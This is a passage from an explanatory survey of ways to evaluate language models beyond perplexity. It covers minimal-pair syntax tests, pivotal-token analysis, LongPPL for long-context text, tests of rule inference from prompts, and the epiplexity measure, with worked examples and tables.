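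Equal task training requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training questions, and reports a similar improvement in agreement between rankings.

### Small-model failures and frontier models

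None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which have solved open mathematical problems. Those models have had extensive training beyond next-token prediction, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet some standard, such as being correct. They can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and writing out the search helped even small models on path-star graphs. The failures of small transformers on those graphs or on taxi routes are therefore poor evidence about what frontier models can do.

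The mathematical arguments still hold for larger models. Average loss can hide a rare error at any scale, and text that fits two causal graphs equally well can't be used to determine which is right, however large the model. But these arguments don't establish how often a particular model goes wrong. A developer who wants to know whether a frontier model keeps track of a long route, for example, has to test it on long routes.

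The proofs also do not show that low perplexity was enough to produce the ability behind them. They resulted from the whole training process, of which next-token prediction was only one part, and from the reasoning that the models write out. They provide little evidence about whether the same model has learned some unrelated structure, such as a city's street map.

Perplexity is most useful before post-training, when a developer is choosing between base models with similar data and architectures. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for frontier models because the leading companies seldom release their base models.

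## Measures for text whose source is unknown

Measuring a model against a perplexity floor, a list of legal moves or an equation of motion requires knowing what produced the data. Nobody knows this for ordinary prose, so evaluators have to rely on partial knowledge. For example, linguists can say which of two sentences is grammatical, even though they can't give the true probability of either.

### Targeted sentence pairs

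"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical, but replacing "are" with "is" makes it ungrammatical. A model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" the higher probability, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Two sentences that differ only in such a detail form a minimal pair.

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) built 34 sets of tests on this principle in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. Most of the sets compare four versions of a sentence. One such sentence is "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" to be the main verb. The table shows how the test varies the sentence, with invented values for the surprisal of "found" (−log₂ of its probability).

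| Version | Beginning of the sentence | Surprisal of "found" |
|---|---|---|
| A | The child kicked in the chaos | 12 bits |
| B | The child forgotten in the chaos | 8 bits |
| C | The child who was kicked in the chaos | 7 bits |
| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos | 6 bits |

A model passes if its surprisal at "found" is lower in both B and C than in A, and if the gap between C and D is smaller than that between A and B. The model in the table passes. The last condition matters because "found" might be more likely after "forgotten" than after "kicked". If that were the whole explanation, the gap between C and D would also be about 4 bits, and the model would fail. Guessing passes about 25% of the tests overall.

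Hu and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network, and a 5-gram model that sees only the previous four words, on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of news text. One is a standard LSTM. The ordered-neurons LSTM has a design that favours nested phrases, and the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) also learns from diagrams of each sentence's structure. The fourth is a transformer with the GPT-2 design. Their perplexities on the same test text were:

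| Model | 1 million | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| 5-gram | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |

The RNNG had a higher perplexity than the LSTM at every size, but its average score on the syntactic tests was clearly better. One model trained with sentence diagrams matched one trained on about 100 times as much plain text. Across the study, architecture affected the syntactic scores more than the amount of training text did.

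The comparison is imperfect because the diagrams gave the RNNG information that the LSTM never received. The RNNG's perplexity is also somewhat too high, because the researchers summed the probabilities of only the most likely diagrams for each sentence. Perplexities in the same row are not strictly comparable, since the vocabulary grew with the training text. The growing vocabulary is probably why the ordered-neurons LSTM seems to get worse between 5 and 14 million tokens.

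The GPT-2 models trained on 14 and 42 million tokens had the lowest perplexities and did about as well on syntax as the released GPT-2, which had over 100 times as much training text. But these models used word pieces taken from the released model, which carry some information from its much larger training set. When Hu and colleagues retrained the same architecture on whole words, perplexity stayed good but the syntactic scores fell sharply. They describe this result as preliminary.

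Newer work also finds that scale alone does little for syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) collected 134 average scores on BLiMP, the large set of minimal pairs. Its regression gives a gain of 0.002 percentage points per extra billion training tokens, or 2 points per trillion. Because the regression is linear, it cannot show gains that come early and then level off, so it probably understates how much data helps small models. *GiLT* (2026) reports that enlarging a plain transformer did not improve its syntactic scores.

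How models compare also depends on the test. One version of GiLT's model, which builds a diagram of a sentence while processing it, beat the plain transformer by 7.6 points on the tests from 2020 but by only 0.6 points on a sample of BLiMP. Another design, Pushdown-LM, did better than the plain transformer on the 2020 tests but worse on BLiMP.

Pairs are necessary because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but people rarely have a reason to say it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) developed this point into a theory and tested it on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. Probability was informative within pairs, where the meaning barely changes, but it did a poor job of separating unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.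 An evaluator therefore can't reliably use a perplexity cut-off to identify ungrammatical sentences.

The main risk with these tests is reading too much into a pass. The 2020 tests cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in an introductory syntax textbook, and a model may pass without representing syntax as a linguist would. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared models' accuracy on BLiMP with how well probes could recover sentence structure from the models' activations, and found that the probe results did not explain BLiMP accuracy.

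### Whether the probability changes at the right words

A model might also give the right sentence lower perplexity because of words unrelated to the grammatical point. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested for this by comparing perplexity token by token. One of their prompts labels "Katherine can't help herself" grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" ungrammatical. A second prompt swaps the two sentences, so both labels are wrong. A model that has learned the rule should give the correct prompt lower perplexity, and most of the difference should come from "herself" and "himself", which Prins and colleagues call the pivotal tokens.

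In this measure, the perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability. Each token's change is the absolute difference between its perplexities in the two prompts, and the pivotal share is the fraction of the total change that comes from the pivotal tokens. Suppose "herself" changes by 6, "himself" by 10, the full stops by 2 and everything else by 6. The pivotal tokens, "herself" and "himself", then account for 16/24 of the total, or 67%.

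Prins and colleagues tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on gender agreement, animacy ("respected by some picture"), ambiguity and stereotypes. The pivotal tokens had more influence than other tokens but did not fully explain the change in perplexity. Accuracy was not correlated with the share of the change that fell on pivotal tokens, so a model could often choose correctly even when much of the change fell on other tokens. In the stereotype task, some of the change fell on the full stops. The researchers conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected linguistic ones.

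The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because a share below 100% is not a fault in itself. Every token after the first pivotal token has a different context in the two prompts, so even a perfect predictor would usually change some of its other probabilities.

The second measure from Prins and colleagues averages the pivotal tokens' shares and subtracts the median share of all tokens. They say a score of 1 means that the pivotal tokens explain everything. But if two pivotal tokens together explain everything, their shares add up to 1 and average only 0.5. The gender and animacy tasks have one pivotal word in each sentence, and the reported maximum for both was about 50%. That may be close to the highest score the formula allows, rather than a sign that half of the change came from somewhere else.

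Using 1/p instead of its logarithm also gives rare tokens a lot of weight. Halving a probability always adds 0.69 nats of loss, but it raises this perplexity by 2 if the probability was 0.5 and by 100 if it was 0.01. Prins and colleagues chose the measure to catch such spikes, but an unimportant rare word can dominate the total. The method is more useful for comparing models on the same sentences than for deciding whether one model has the "right reason".

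### Scoring only the words that need distant text

Prins and colleagues could choose the important words in advance because they knew what distinguished each pair. In a long report, nobody has marked the words that depend on something said many pages earlier. Ordinary perplexity averages these words with many easier ones, which dilutes their effect on the score. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LongPPL, a measure that uses a strong language model, the evaluator, to find these words.

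The evaluator predicts each token twice, once with all the earlier text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. The gain from distant text is

gain = ln P(token | all earlier text) − ln P(token | last 4,096 tokens).

LongPPL keeps a token only if the gain is above 2 and the evaluator's ln P with all the earlier text is above −2. The distant text must therefore make the token at least 7.4 times as probable, and the evaluator must give it a probability of at least 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens.

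In one test, a model receives a long list of numbered records and must give the number in the line labelled "tender-clause". Most of the answer repeats the question's wording, and only the number, 45129, depends on the list. Suppose the evaluator gives the number's first token a probability of 0.9 with the whole list and 0.001 without it. The gain is ln 900, or 6.8, and the log probability with the list is ln 0.9, or −0.1. The token meets both conditions, so LongPPL keeps it. If the word "line" has a probability of 0.95 with the list and 0.94 without it, the gain is only 0.01 and LongPPL drops it. On this test, where the answers are known, the two conditions distinguished answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy.

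Fang and colleagues then computed both kinds of perplexity on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared them with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure has a correlation with those scores close to −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL with gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
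| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Ordinary perplexity has done poorly with other models too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three other studies in which perplexity on long texts did not track long-context comprehension. LongPPL also did well with two other evaluators, one with only 8 billion parameters.

The middle row shows that the correlation depends heavily on the selection rule. This measure uses the same two probabilities but gives every token some weight, with more for tokens that gain more, and most of the correlation disappears. One reason may be that distant text helps many tokens slightly. LongPPL ignores these small improvements, while the measure in the middle row counts them. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting,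 whereas fewer than 10% of the tokens in the government reports had a gain above 2.

LongPPL can mislead because it covers only the dependencies that the evaluator can already use. If a word follows from a subtle argument 50 pages earlier and the evaluator misses the connection, LongPPL drops the word, so a better model's success in predicting it doesn't count. The words it keeps are probably often names and numbers that can be copied from earlier in the text. Still, LongPPL correlated most strongly with scores on LongBench, which consists mainly of realistic tasks such as summarizing and answering questions from several documents.

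LongPPL also suits some texts better than others. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than 10 selected tokens because their scores are sometimes extremely high. For short passages of written-out reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found ordinary perplexity to be the better guide. Its rank correlation was 0.82 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

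### Putting a known source in the prompt

Testers can also avoid the problem of an unknown source by giving a language model a sequence from an artificial source and asking it to continue. They know the rule that generates the sequence, but the model has to infer it from the prompt. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of the letters A, B and C in which the probabilities for the next letter depend on the last one, two, four or eight letters. This number is called the order of the source.

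They scored the continuations in two ways. Context gain is the average of

ln q(letter | recent letters) − ln q(letter),

where q is the true source, so it is high when the model writes letters that the rule makes likely at that point. Rule divergence compares the true next-letter probabilities after each history with the frequencies in the model's continuation. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match, and weights each history by how often it occurs.

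A small example shows why the two scores can disagree. Suppose A usually leads to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8, and the other two letters have probability 0.1 each. Over a long continuation, three ways of writing would score as follows:

| Continuation | Context gain (nats) | Rule divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the true probabilities | 0.46 | 0 |
| Always writes the likeliest letter | 0.88 | 0.07 |
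| Chooses letters at random | −0.51 | 0.12 |

A model that always writes ABCABC… has nearly twice the context gain of a perfect imitation, although it removes all the randomness from the rule. A high context gain shows that a model is using the recent letters, but not that it has the right probabilities.

Wang and colleagues found such disagreements in practice. Context gain was often positive for orders 1 to 4, but some models with a high gain gave probabilities that differed from the true ones. At order 8, context gain fell sharply for most models and rule divergence rose. Neither longer prompts nor telling the model the rule and its probabilities reliably helped.

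Part of the rise at order 8 is probably not caused by the models. There are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible histories of eight letters, but the longest prompt had only 2,048 letters, so most of the rule never appears in it. Also, when a history occurs only once in the continuation, the letter that followed it has a frequency of 100%, which looks like a large error even if the model is perfect. The best evidence of a real failure is therefore that a simple program had a lower rule divergence at order 8 than any of the language models. The program counts what followed each history in the prompt and uses shorter histories when it has no match.

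The same study used games of Rock-Paper-Scissors to show how matching frequencies can hide a wrong rule. Some players chose moves at random with fixed probabilities, and others followed a rule such as copying the opponent's last move. The models had to identify each player's strategy and continue the game. They got the strategy wrong in 282 cases, but in 41.8% of these the proportions of rock, paper and scissors in the continuation were within 0.02 of the correct ones (by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1).

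Seeing more of a game did not help the models identify strategies and often made them worse at it, although a simple statistical program identified every strategy at every length. The models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are no longer among the strongest. Success on such a task would also show only that a model can infer a rule from a prompt, not that it has learned the structure of its training text.

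### Measuring how much structure a model absorbs

The measures so far test for structure that somebody has specified in advance. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Epiplexity is the total amount of structure, of any kind, that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

The idea comes from data compression. To send a dataset X to someone, you can send a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, followed by a code for the actual data based on those probabilities. The total length in bits is

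|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is its expected total loss on the data. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the shortest total. Its length, |P*|, is the epiplexity. Its expected loss is the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that time limit.

Suppose that, for Zero-One-Random, a program that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip takes 50 bits to write, and one that uses the three-step cycle takes 200 bits. For 3,000 symbols, the coin-flip program needs 50 + 3,000 bits and the cycle program needs 200 + 1,000. The cycle program has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 200 bits and the remaining randomness is 1,000 bits. For only 150 symbols, the totals are 50 + 150 and 200 + 50, so the coin-flip program has the smaller total and the epiplexity is 50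 bits. Structure counts toward epiplexity only if the data are long enough for it to save more bits than its description adds.

Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because the best model of it is the short coin-flip program. A string that alternates 0 and 1 also has almost none, because its pattern takes few bits to describe. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains many patterns worth learning.

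Finzi and colleagues show the contrast with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers gave transformers random rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict each row's state 48 steps later.

| Rule | Remaining randomness | Epiplexity | Training loss |
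|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly reaches its minimum |
| 30 | High | Low | Hardly falls |
| 54 | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

The starting row determines the answer, so the floor is zero for all three rules. Rule 30 looks like noise only because the models lack the computing power to work out the result. The time-bounded entropy can therefore be far above the floor.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler method takes the loss on each training token when the model first processes it, subtracts the final model's loss on that token, and adds up the differences. The total is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss starts 2 bits per token above its final value and falls to it in a straight line over a billion tokens, the estimate is a billion bits,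 or 125 megabytes.

A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on text generated by the first, the teacher. At each step, it counts the bits needed to transmit the teacher's text to the student, roughly the divergence between their predictions. This gives an actual code for the student, but takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate usually gives a value several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch and could train a network directly.

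The area method is easy to misuse on a single training run, because a learning rate that is too low enlarges the area by slowing the fall in loss, even if the final model is no better. Finzi and colleagues therefore look for the model size and training settings that give the shortest total description for a given amount of computation. Epiplexity is also defined for a dataset and a computing budget, not for a finished model, so it can't directly rank two models with the same loss.

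### Worse loss and better transfer in chess

The experiment most relevant to perplexity used the same chess games in two formats. One format gives each game's moves followed by the final board, and the other gives the board first. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor would have the same total loss in either order. For a real model, working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves from the board is much harder.

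With enough computation, the board-first format gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on two new tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the board-first models were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Choosing the format with the lower loss would therefore have meant choosing the one that transferred less well.

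The researchers suggest that the harder task forced the models to develop a richer representation of the board. A simpler explanation may be that judging a position requires reading a written board and predicting something from it, which the board-first models were trained to do throughout. In the other format, the board came at the end, so the models rarely had to predict anything from a complete one. An experiment that varied the epiplexity while keeping the similarity between the training format and the new task the same would help to separate these explanations.

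Evidence from ordinary text is consistent with the proposal but indirect. A 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on benchmarks when its training favoured data on which the loss was falling fastest than when it used standard sampling. The estimated epiplexity was also higher. But favouring such data tends to enlarge the area under the loss curve, so the higher estimate is not surprising.

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of what it is, and that the structure may be irrelevant to a given task. In another experiment with rule 54, they compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the intermediate rows. As the computing budget grew, the direct models gave shorter descriptions of the data, and the estimated epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models gave the shortest description, and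 the epiplexity dropped abruptly. This is probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule itself, while the direct models had accumulated a large set of approximate patterns. If so, the models that recovered the generating structure had the lower epiplexity.
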